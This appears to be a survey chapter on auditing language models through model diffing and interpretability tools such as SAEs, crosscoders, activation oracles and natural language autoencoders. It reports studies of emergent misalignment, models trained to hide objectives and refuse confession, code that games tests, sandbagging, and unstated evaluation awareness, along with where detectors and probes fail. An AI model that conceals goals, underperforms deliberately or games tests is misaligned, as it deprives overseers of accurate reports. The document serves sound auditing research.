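An average difference is a single direction that may mix several changes together. An SAE can separate them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used one to study emergent misalignment. When they trained GPT-4o on bad advice in a single field, it also became malicious in unrelated conversations. For example, a version trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

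The OpenAI team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the original model's activations and compared the models in four steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the malicious behaviour.
2. Rank the features by how much more active they are after fine-tuning, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each of these features, and keep the ten that most strongly control the behaviour.
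4. Read the text on which these ten are most active.

The strongest feature, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on speech by morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Several other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the behaviour in the fine-tuned models. The change in this one feature also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

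Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Some of these characters would give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens them, including the rest of their behaviour. This would tie a change visible across many topics to a handful of features.

The feature sometimes became more active before the behaviour appeared. When the team mixed good and bad training examples, the feature's activation rose noticeably at 5% bad examples, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The score rose above zero at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. An auditor who already knew about this feature could therefore have had a warning before misalignment showed in the model's replies.

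Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues acknowledge that the circumstances were favourable. They already knew the behaviour, had prompts that triggered it and could grade it automatically, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. They also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But they chose the final ten features by measuring their effect on a known behaviour, and they don't know how well that step would work if the behaviour were unknown.

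GPT-4o is also a closed model, so outsiders couldn't repeat the analysis on it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues did similar work on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering a single feature in an aligned model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

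### Added or amplified?

A feature that becomes more active after fine-tuning need not be new. Since the toxic persona direction already works in the original GPT-4o, fine-tuning seems to have amplified something that was there before. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes this argument more directly. It extracts a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists and tests them against random sets with the same number of directions.

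The distinction affects what an auditor can say about the cause. If the base model already contains the direction, other fine-tuning or a suitable prompt may activate it too, and removing the bad training examples won't remove the capacity. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) run a simple check by steering the base model with the direction found in the fine-tuned one. If the base model then shows the behaviour, fine-tuning did not have to create it from nothing.

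An SAE trained only on the original model can also miss changes. If fine-tuning creates a direction that the original model never used, the SAE has no feature for it, and the change ends up in the error term. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to train the SAE on the differences between the two models' activations. Another is to train one dictionary on both models.

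### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is an SAE that reads the activations of two models on the same text and rebuilds both from a single list of features. Each feature has one activation f, but a separate direction d for each model:

base activation ≈ f₁ × d₁(base) + f₂ × d₂(base) + …

chat activation ≈ f₁ × d₁(chat) + f₂ × d₂(chat) + …

A feature that helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations has no use for a direction in the base model, so the length of that direction should shrink towards zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, turn the two lengths into a score:

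score = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / longer of the two)

With lengths of 2.0 in both models, the score is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. With 2.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, the score is 0.975. A feature is called "chat-only" if it scores above 0.9 and "base-only" if it scores below 0.1.

The danger is that training can shrink a direction to zero even though the base model has the concept. The original crosscoder keeps its code sparse with a penalty, known as an L1 penalty, that grows with each feature's activation and with the lengths of both its directions. Suppose a feature is active at 1, and the concept contributes 2.0 to the chat model's activation and 0.1 to the base model's. If the penalty is 0.3 times the length, training minimises:

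(contribution − length)² + 0.3 × length

The best length is the contribution minus 0.15, or zero if that is negative. This gives 1.85 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The score is 1, so the auditor would report that the concept exists only in the chat model, although the base model has a weak version of it.

The penalty can also split a shared concept into two features. One shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model incurs the same penalty as a chat-only feature and a base-only feature together, each with a direction of length 1. Training therefore does not favour the shared feature, and the auditor may see two differences where there are none. Minder and colleagues found chat-only and base-only features whose directions were identical.

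To detect such errors, they find the multiplier that makes the chat-only feature's contribution best fit the base model's activations, do the same for the chat model, and divide the first multiplier by the second. If the multipliers are 0.6 and 1.0, the ratio is 0.6, so much of the feature is present in the base model. A ratio near zero supports the claim that the feature is specific to the chat model. They can also tell which of the two problems occurred by applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error.

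In Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the original kind of crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed this test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with no penalty on length. It instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of text. Each active feature takes up one of these places, so using two features for one concept wastes a place. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

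They also checked whether the features account for how the chat model behaves. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how much its predictions differed from the real chat model's. They split the new crosscoder's 3,176 highest-scoring features in half by score. On the first few words of a reply, adding the upper half reduced this difference by 50%, while adding the lower half reduced it by only 6%. With the original crosscoder, a high score did not indicate which features mattered.

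Many of the chat-only features were easy to interpret. Some respond to particular kinds of harmful request, one to false statements by the user, and one to questions about the model's own feelings. But the dictionary was incomplete, since over full replies the crosscoder's error accounted for at least as much of the difference between the two models as all its features did. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that now activates in different situations.

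Narrow fine-tuning causes a further problem because it may change the activations only slightly and on few inputs. A crosscoder can ignore such a change and still rebuild activations on ordinary text almost as well, so its features tend to represent what the models share. Kassem and colleagues also train the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models using only features outside a shared set. On ten test models, their method found features that control the planted behaviours, and it roughly matched the averaged activation differences. These models were also narrowly trained, so the worry about realism applies here too.

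### Models with no common ancestor

If the developer hasn't published the base model, the auditor can compare the model with one from another family. Jiralerspong and Bricken built a crosscoder for this, with some features reserved for each model and the rest shared. They used it to compare Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Changing the Qwen feature altered how much the model censored itself on sensitive topics, and increasing the Llama feature produced claims of American superiority.

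A reserved feature has no direction in the other model by design, so its place in the dictionary doesn't prove that the other model lacks the concept. On artificial data with known concepts, the method found more of the real differences than an ordinary crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. The researchers think this is a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking one too many. Unlike a comparison with a base model, this comparison can't show which stage of training produced a difference.

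### A reference atlas built from a panel

A comparison with one unrelated model also does not show which of the two is unusual. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) uses a three-stage audit to compare a new model with a panel of four others. All the models are open-weight chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

First, the researchers train one dictionary of 65,536 features, called the atlas, on the whole panel. For each text, an encoder reads the activations of all four models and produces a single code z. A separate decoder for each model then rebuilds that model's activation from z. The researchers leave the atlas unchanged after training, so they need to label its features only once.

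When a new model arrives, they run it and the panel on the same neutral text. They fit only a linear decoder D, which predicts the new model's activation h from the panel's code:

h ≈ D × z

This describes the new model in terms of features that already have labels. The remainder r is whatever the panel's code can't predict:

r = h − D × z

Finally, they train a small SAE on r, the difference between h and its prediction. If h is (1.9, 0.8) and the prediction is (1.8, 0.1), the SAE receives (0.1, 0.7). It doesn't need features for anything the panel already explains, so what is peculiar to the new model should stand out. But r also contains anything that a linear decoder fails to predict, even if the panel models have the same concept in another form.

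To test this, Wu and Che trained three hidden objectives into Mistral 7B and into Qwen2.5 7B, then audited each model with a separate atlas that excluded it. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert brand, to defend Ptolemy's theory that planets move on epicycles, and to advocate belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each objective, they collected answers that showed it and answers to control prompts, trained the small SAE on both, and ranked its features by how much more active they were on the answers that showed the objective.

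A feature for the planted objective ranked first for all three objectives in all six runs (three random seeds on each of the two models). On Mistral, the best matching feature ranked 12th on average with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder that compared Mistral with Llama. Wu and Che did not retrain these alternatives for Qwen, so the advantage over them was shown on only one model.

The comparison favours the atlas in other ways too. Its small SAE was trained on a few hundred transcripts chosen around the objective, while the alternatives were trained on 400 million tokens, which may account for part of the gap. The crosscoder also had to compare the altered Mistral with Llama, whereas an auditor with the unaltered Mistral could compare the two directly. Most importantly, the ranking relied on prompts that already brought out the objective, so the test measures how well the method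 finds the feature behind a known behaviour, not whether it would reveal a behaviour nobody suspects.

The features controlled the objectives. Across all six combinations of objective and model, subtracting the directions of the top six features during generation reduced the share of answers showing the objective from 100% to 0%. The control answers stayed at 0%, but they had never shown the objective, so this is weak evidence about side effects. The researchers note that the intervention can make answers generic.

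### The political finding in Qwen

Wu and Che also audited the unaltered Qwen2.5 7B, leaving it out of the panel. The panel's features predicted its activations poorly. Replacing those activations with the atlas's prediction disturbed Qwen's next-token probabilities about seven times as much as when Qwen was in the panel. When Mistral was left out in the same way, the features predicted its activations about as well as those of a panel member.

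On political prompts, the small SAE found a cluster of Qwen features for emergency restrictions, suspending the media during unrest, and arguments that put public order above individual rights. When the researchers suppressed this cluster, the share of answers that refused to engage with a political topic fell from 100% to 64%, and the share that framed a social issue in terms of law and order fell from 100% to 42%, with each share measured on 1,000 answers. Answers to 100 prompts on subjects such as mathematics, recipes and weather hardly changed.

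The finding is relative to the panel. Its four members were all trained in the West, and if the panel had included models closer to Qwen, the shared atlas might have contained the same features. A bias shared by all the panel's members would also count as normal. Each measure used only 20 prompts, a program scored the answers, and there was no known right answer to compare with. The Communist Party feature in Qwen3-8B suggests a similar conclusion, but that comparison also used a Western model as its reference.

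### Comparing only the outputs

An auditor can also compare what two models write. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of replies, and software grouped similar differences. The language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers", and a judge checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts.

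They compared this with a method based on SAE features, and the two predicted differences on new prompts about equally well. The language model alone described the differences in broader terms, while the SAE method often pointed to particular words or symbols. Both methods needed only API access, because the SAE belonged to a separate model that read the finished replies. The comparison therefore doesn't show that reading outputs is as good as looking inside the audited models.

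The individual cases are the most useful evidence for auditors. Both methods detected that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The judge found this difference in only 3.4% of the new pairs, but always in the right model. The plain language model also detected that the average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. In two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found undocumented changes in style, and the researchers confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Outsiders could not have compared activations in these versions because the model is closed.

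Neither method found the planted behaviour in a Gemma model that silently assumed its user was female. Both instead reported shorter and poorer answers, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never stated the assumption in its replies to these prompts. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not test this.

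### Choosing a comparison

The methods answer different questions, and each needs different access:

| What the auditor compares | Access needed | What it can add | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | API for both models | How behaviour changed, in plain words | Anything the prompts don't bring out, and the cause inside the model |
| Average activations | Weights of both | The subject of narrow training, even on unrelated text | Broad or well-mixed training |
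| Activity of one model's SAE features | Weights of both, and an SAE | Which existing features fine-tuning strengthened | Directions that the SAE has no feature for |
| Features of a crosscoder | Weights of both, and new training | Features that may belong to only one model | Small or rare changes, unless its training targets them |
| A new model and a panel | Weights of all the models | What is unusual about a model whose base is unavailable | Whatever the panel shares, and when the model learned it |

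An auditor who has both sets of weights could reasonably start with outputs and average activations, because neither requires training a dictionary. If the activations point to finance and the replies don't, the auditor can write prompts about money and look again. A crosscoder is worth the extra computation when the auditor needs to know which features changed. Any feature it marks as new should go through the same ablation and labelling tests as any other candidate, because fine-tuning changes many things unrelated to the behaviour under audit.

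Comparing a model with its base model can't reveal a problem the base model already had. If both versions flatter users equally, subtracting one from the other removes the evidence, and the auditor has to examine the model on its own or choose a different reference.

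## Do component-level tools help auditors find hidden behaviours and capabilities?

A component-level tool can explain a known behaviour well and still be of little use for finding an unknown one. An auditor who knows that a model flatters users can build contrast pairs, rank the units and test the top ones, but an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model has no behaviour metric to start from. Most of the evidence about features and circuits comes from the easier case, where the behaviour is already known. For example, OpenAI's researchers already knew about the malicious replies when they found the toxic persona feature.

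Researchers use auditing games to study the harder task of finding an unknown behaviour. One group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and a second group tries to find it without knowing anything about the training.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game that other researchers have since reused. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the test model, a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Its objective was to do whatever reward models score highly. (A reward model rates a chat model's replies during training, and the chat model learns to write replies that get high ratings.)

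The model first learned from synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing this. The game therefore combines both tasks, because an auditor has to find the odd habits and then the single motive that explains them. An auditor could easily notice a habit such as adding chocolate to recipes without discovering the motive.

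*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people audited the model and three found the objective. In a later experiment, researchers replaced the teams with a language-model agent and gave it an SAE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agent could succeed when the SAE's training data included the synthetic documents, but failed when it did not. They worry that the SAE may have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools that succeeded in earlier rounds did so by helping the auditor trace the behaviour back to the training data.

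Developers of open-weight models often publish the weights without the data, so an auditor who has only the weights shouldn't expect SAEs to do as well as they did in this experiment.

### AuditBench

One test model can't show which tools help in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another invents citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways:

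- Transcripts: they fine-tuned the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour.
- Documents: they fine-tuned it on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of replies that didn't confess. A method called KTO also used confessions as examples of what to avoid, and produced models that confessed less often. Combining the fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession gave 56 models.

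The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the test model and usually had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if a second language model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. The agent knew that there was a hidden behaviour to find, but not what it was.

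| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's turn with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, a program that holds test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

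In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. Sampling the user's turn makes the model write what the user would say next, and prefilling starts its reply with words the auditor has chosen. In the successful versions, another language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the method and returned all the results. These tools use only the model's outputs, but some need more access than a standard API provides. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) classes sampling from the user's turn as a non-standard form of black-box access.

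Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five white-box tools: SAE features, activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations), two kinds of steering, and the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, to see which tokens that activation already makes likely. The table gives the average effect of the five tools, compared with chat alone.

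| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Supervised fine-tuning | Almost none (about 34% either way) |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

The white-box tools helped only on the models easiest to audit. Narrow training on documents can leave unusually readable traces, so this gain may not carry over to ordinary models. The researchers had also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all trained against confession with supervised fine-tuning, which could account for part of the gain. Each row covers only 14 models, so the two losses are better evidence that the tools didn't help than that they did harm. On the hardest models, whose behaviours were planted with transcripts and which were trained with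 KTO, no tool of any kind raised success by more than 2.1 points.

### One case in which SAE features helped

SAEs provided little benefit on any of the four types of model, but they clearly helped in one case, where the test model was sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE tool.

The tool collected activations from one layer on 50 general questions and listed the most active features at each token. A language model then discarded the tokens whose features had no common theme. The remaining features included some for AI governance and some for criticism of government. These led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it kept asking until the bias showed in the replies. The evidence for the bias came from this prompting, and the agent didn't establish that the features caused the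 bias.

Other tools did better on the same model. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either prefilling or text completion, when another model generated the prompts. The audited model was also one of the 12 used to develop the tools. The result therefore shows that SAE features can give an auditor a useful lead, but not that the auditor needed them.

In another case, none of the white-box tools helped. The test model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the agent made the model write user turns, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents to have it, and in 14 of 16 on the version trained on transcripts. Both versions had also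 been trained not to confess, using supervised fine-tuning.

### Why good evidence did not always help the agent

Some tools produced relevant evidence without raising the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

One problem is that agents didn't use their tools enough, or used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents used prefilling, they often made the model start with words it would probably have written anyway.

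Tools could also distract the agent. When it read Petri's reports, it sent the test model about a third as many questions of its own, and in half of those runs it used them to test ideas from the reports, such as a drive for self-preservation. Across all the models, it found the strong concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs with the reports, down from 60 with chat alone. However, it found deference to users who are wrong in 41 runs, up from 17. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent spent its time investigating them.

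The third reason is that an auditor can have the right evidence and still not think of the right explanation. One test model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the tests' expected answers. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for this kind of cheating. The agent also misinterpreted evidence from prompting. Petri's reports described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

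These failures partly reflect the agent's limitations. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap, and a person who knows the field might have recognised the programming feature as a clue. But the team also found the raw output of white-box tools too long and noisy to use without several rounds of filtering. An auditor should therefore judge a tool by whether people or agents reach the right conclusion with it, not by whether someone who already knows the answer can find signs of it in the output.

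### Activation oracles

Several newer tools try to close this gap by producing sentences instead of lists of features. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under audit. The auditor writes a question with a placeholder token in it, and the software adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that token:

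new activation = h + (length of h) × v / (length of v)

The added vector keeps the direction of v but always has the same length as h. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the software shrinks v to length 10 before adding it.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the place where the activations came from. Training took only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model. The training data included no activations from fine-tuned models, so audits of fine-tuned models test whether the oracle generalises.

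Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models trained to keep secrets and compared the results with those in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. In one set, each model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that follow an encoded instruction without revealing it, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret.

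In each case, the auditor knew what kind of secret to ask about, so these results measure how well an oracle retrieves a known type of information. In a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned six models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, mixed with ordinary chat. Given the difference between the activations before and after fine-tuning, the oracle identified the field about as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. In AuditBench, where the auditor did not know the behaviour, activation oracles were one of the two strongest white-box tools. They beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours but did worse than the best prompting tools.

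Oracles also make things up, and their answers can be too vague to check. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that an oracle can also work out the nearby text from the activation and answer from that text alone. The answer may be correct, but an auditor could have got it by reading the prompt. To discourage this, the researchers split a model's written reasoning in two and trained oracles on questions about the second part, using only activations from the first. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but the improved oracles still frequently invent details.

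An auditor can reduce these errors by asking the same question several times and discarding cases where the answers disagree. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Agreement is easy to measure on this task because the answers are short, but it is harder to measure for a question such as "Why did the model refuse?" Ten answers can also agree on the same mistake.

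A "no" from an oracle is especially weak evidence. Oracles based on Qwen often answer "no" to yes-or-no questions regardless of what is asked. On one test for flattery, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing. But when Bauer and colleagues compared the logits for "yes" and "no", they got an AUC of 0.83, so the activations contained useful information.

### Natural language autoencoders

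With an oracle, the auditor has to think of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this step with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which use two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

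If the average error is 0.3 and the average distance from the mean is 1.0, the score is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. A description can score well without being true or even readable. The descriptions stay readable largely because the researchers first trained both models on readable summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries by imagining what a language model would be processing as it read a text. The descriptions should be informative because one that left out everything important would be hard to turn back into the activation.

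An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the auditor in a test of NLAs on the reward-model game. Without access to the training data, the agent identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in fewer than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's output described this as an example of a known reward-model bias. SAE features revealed individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but not the motive behind them. SAEs did not reliably improve results in any version of the test.

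Most runs with an NLA still failed, and the researchers had some help that an ordinary auditor would lack. They applied the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but not reward models. The researchers had also added a grading rule that gave more credit to evidence from a model's internals. They fixed the rules before grading all the runs, but the change favours this kind of tool.

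NLAs were also less useful than the training data. The agent did well when it could search only the early training text, which contained the invented Oxford study, and adding an NLA didn't improve its results. NLAs mainly helped the agent explain odd habits it had already noticed, and didn't significantly increase the number it found.

Anthropic also uses NLAs on its own models before release, to look for signs that a model treats a conversation as a test without saying so. In one test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 takes destructive actions while coding, NLA text contained such signs in 16% of conversations, though the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was below 1% in real conversations with users. Nobody can check these percentages directly, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that the measure generally fell when they made test prompts more realistic, and rose when they steered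 the model towards treating the conversation as a test. They recommend using it to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model suspects a test.

### Introspection adapters

An introspection adapter is a small set of weights added to a model to make it describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each fine-tuned to have a known behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained a single adapter to make any of these versions state its behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new fine-tuned version of Llama and ask that version whether it does anything unusual.

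On AuditBench, an agent using the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but the current version of AuditBench reports 58.0% for text completion, so the adapter's lead may be very small. Without the agent, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

The adapter was less successful at explaining a behaviour. On a copy of the reward-model test model built from Llama, it revealed 16 of the 52 preferences in 100 questions, compared with 2 when the model answered without it. None of the answers stated that the model was trying to please reward models, so an auditor would have had a good list of preferences but not the reason for them.

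Adapters also work less well on behaviours that were already in the model before fine-tuning. Shenoy and colleagues tested two AuditBench behaviours. The adapter reported them in 22% and 26% of answers when fine-tuning added them later, but in 8% and 10% when they were already in the starting model during the adapter's training.

### Why a description names no component

Descriptions in words are easier to use than lists of features, but they don't show which of the model's components produce a behaviour. An NLA takes a whole activation as input, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it isn't possible to tell which part of that activation led to the text. The text also doesn't identify the heads and neurons that wrote the information into the activation, or the later components that use it. An introspection adapter gives even less detail, because its report isn't about any particular activation.

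The descriptions can also be wrong, because the verbaliser is a full language model and can draw conclusions that the audited model never drew. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general topic were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor can check claims about the prompt by reading it, but has no similar way to check claims about what the model is "thinking".

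A description can still give auditors a hypothesis to test on the model's components. Claude Opus 4.6 once used a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied on its own result. The researchers checked this by tracing which features contributed to the reply, and found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 had more influence than one for numbers ending in 92.

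### Capabilities a model does not display

A model may also have an ability that it doesn't show in tests. If it underperforms deliberately, researchers call this sandbagging. Sandbagging could lead an auditor to clear a dangerous model, and the auditor can't ask the model to repeat the behaviour, because it consists of not doing something.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well auditors can detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, performing below their real ability on some tests, and the red team could verify this because it knew how to bring out their full performance. The other three were benign, though two of these had odd habits. A blue team, which knew it was looking for sandbagging, had to identify which models were doing it and on which tests.

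In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using deception probes. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could train the models further. The table shows the team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
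| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than expected from coin tosses. The rules counted a sandbagger as caught only if the team was at least 90% confident, so the team probably overstated its confidence. In an earlier trial with simpler models, it had caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

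Output tests caused many of the errors. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers and recommended it as the only model fit for release. The team was most suspicious of Yew, which was a copy of its small trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. It expected Yew to be more capable than the reference and interpreted ordinary mistakes as deliberate. Changing the prompt didn't separate the benign models from the others either, because even unrelated prompts sometimes raised benign models' scores.

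The probes did better. They were built from activations recorded while the model played an honest or a dishonest character. Their scores were clearly higher on Cedar across many tests, including questions it answered correctly. But they didn't detect Oak, and Baobab's habit of using double negatives triggered them. The blue team saw the signal on Cedar but didn't trust it enough to change its verdict.

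Further training was the most effective method. The team fine-tuned models on a single correct solution to a test problem and measured how much their scores on that test rose. This revealed Cedar's hidden capability. The team had no time to train Yew, or to train any model on a hacking task. Training Oak on other tasks had not changed its hacking score, which made the team less suspicious of it, but when the researchers later trained it on a hacking task, that score rose by about 35 percentage points. False alarms remained a problem, since Baobab's score on hard science questions also rose by 10 points.

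Taylor and colleagues examined SAE features only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. Features for programming errors, hedging and refusal were among the most active in Cedar and Oak. However, the most active feature in the original Llama model on the same tests was for refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken that for a sign of sandbagging. The researchers were divided on whether SAEs would have helped the blue team.

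Shenoy and colleagues later tried an introspection adapter on Cedar and Oak. It reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for other test models that weren't sandbagging. If one model in ten sandbags, a single answer reporting it raises the probability that the model is sandbagging from 10% to only about 19%. That is enough to justify further investigation, but not to conclude that the model is sandbagging. The adapter also failed to identify what the two models were doing, even though the researchers used a version trained on other sandbagging models because it did better on this test.

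The study can't give reliable error rates because it had only one blue team and ten models across the trial and final games. The red team also trained the underperformance in directly. A model that sandbagged in pursuit of its own goals might be more resistant to further training, or might reveal the sandbagging in its written reasoning.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

An auditor needs only one success to show that a capability is present. If a model solves hacking problems after training on a single example, most of the skill was probably there already. Internal evidence can also reveal knowledge that the model never states. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) applies the logit lens to a model that gives hints about the word "smile" without ever saying it. The lens assigns the word a high probability around layers 30 to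 37.

Even so, the auditor has to check whether the evidence shows a hidden capability. If a feature for hacking activates on a text about hacking, this shows that the model represents the topic, but the model may not be able to break into a computer. Training meant to reveal a hidden skill can also teach the model a new one. In the sandbagging study, most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe after training on one example, because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves.

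To show that a capability is absent, the auditor would have to rule out every prompt, every layer and every form in which the model might store it. A search can easily miss something. In the reward-model game, the objective was certainly in the model, but neither SAE features nor an NLA on a later layer revealed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. A tool that relies on verbal descriptions might then find nothing, however often the auditor used it.

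Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden capability. The auditor's tool detects the capability in 30% of models that have it and raises a false alarm in 2% of those that don't. If the tool finds something, the probability rises to 79%. If it finds nothing, the probability falls only to 15%. A more sensitive tool would make a negative result more informative, but the auditor can measure its sensitivity only on test models, which may be easier to audit than the real one.

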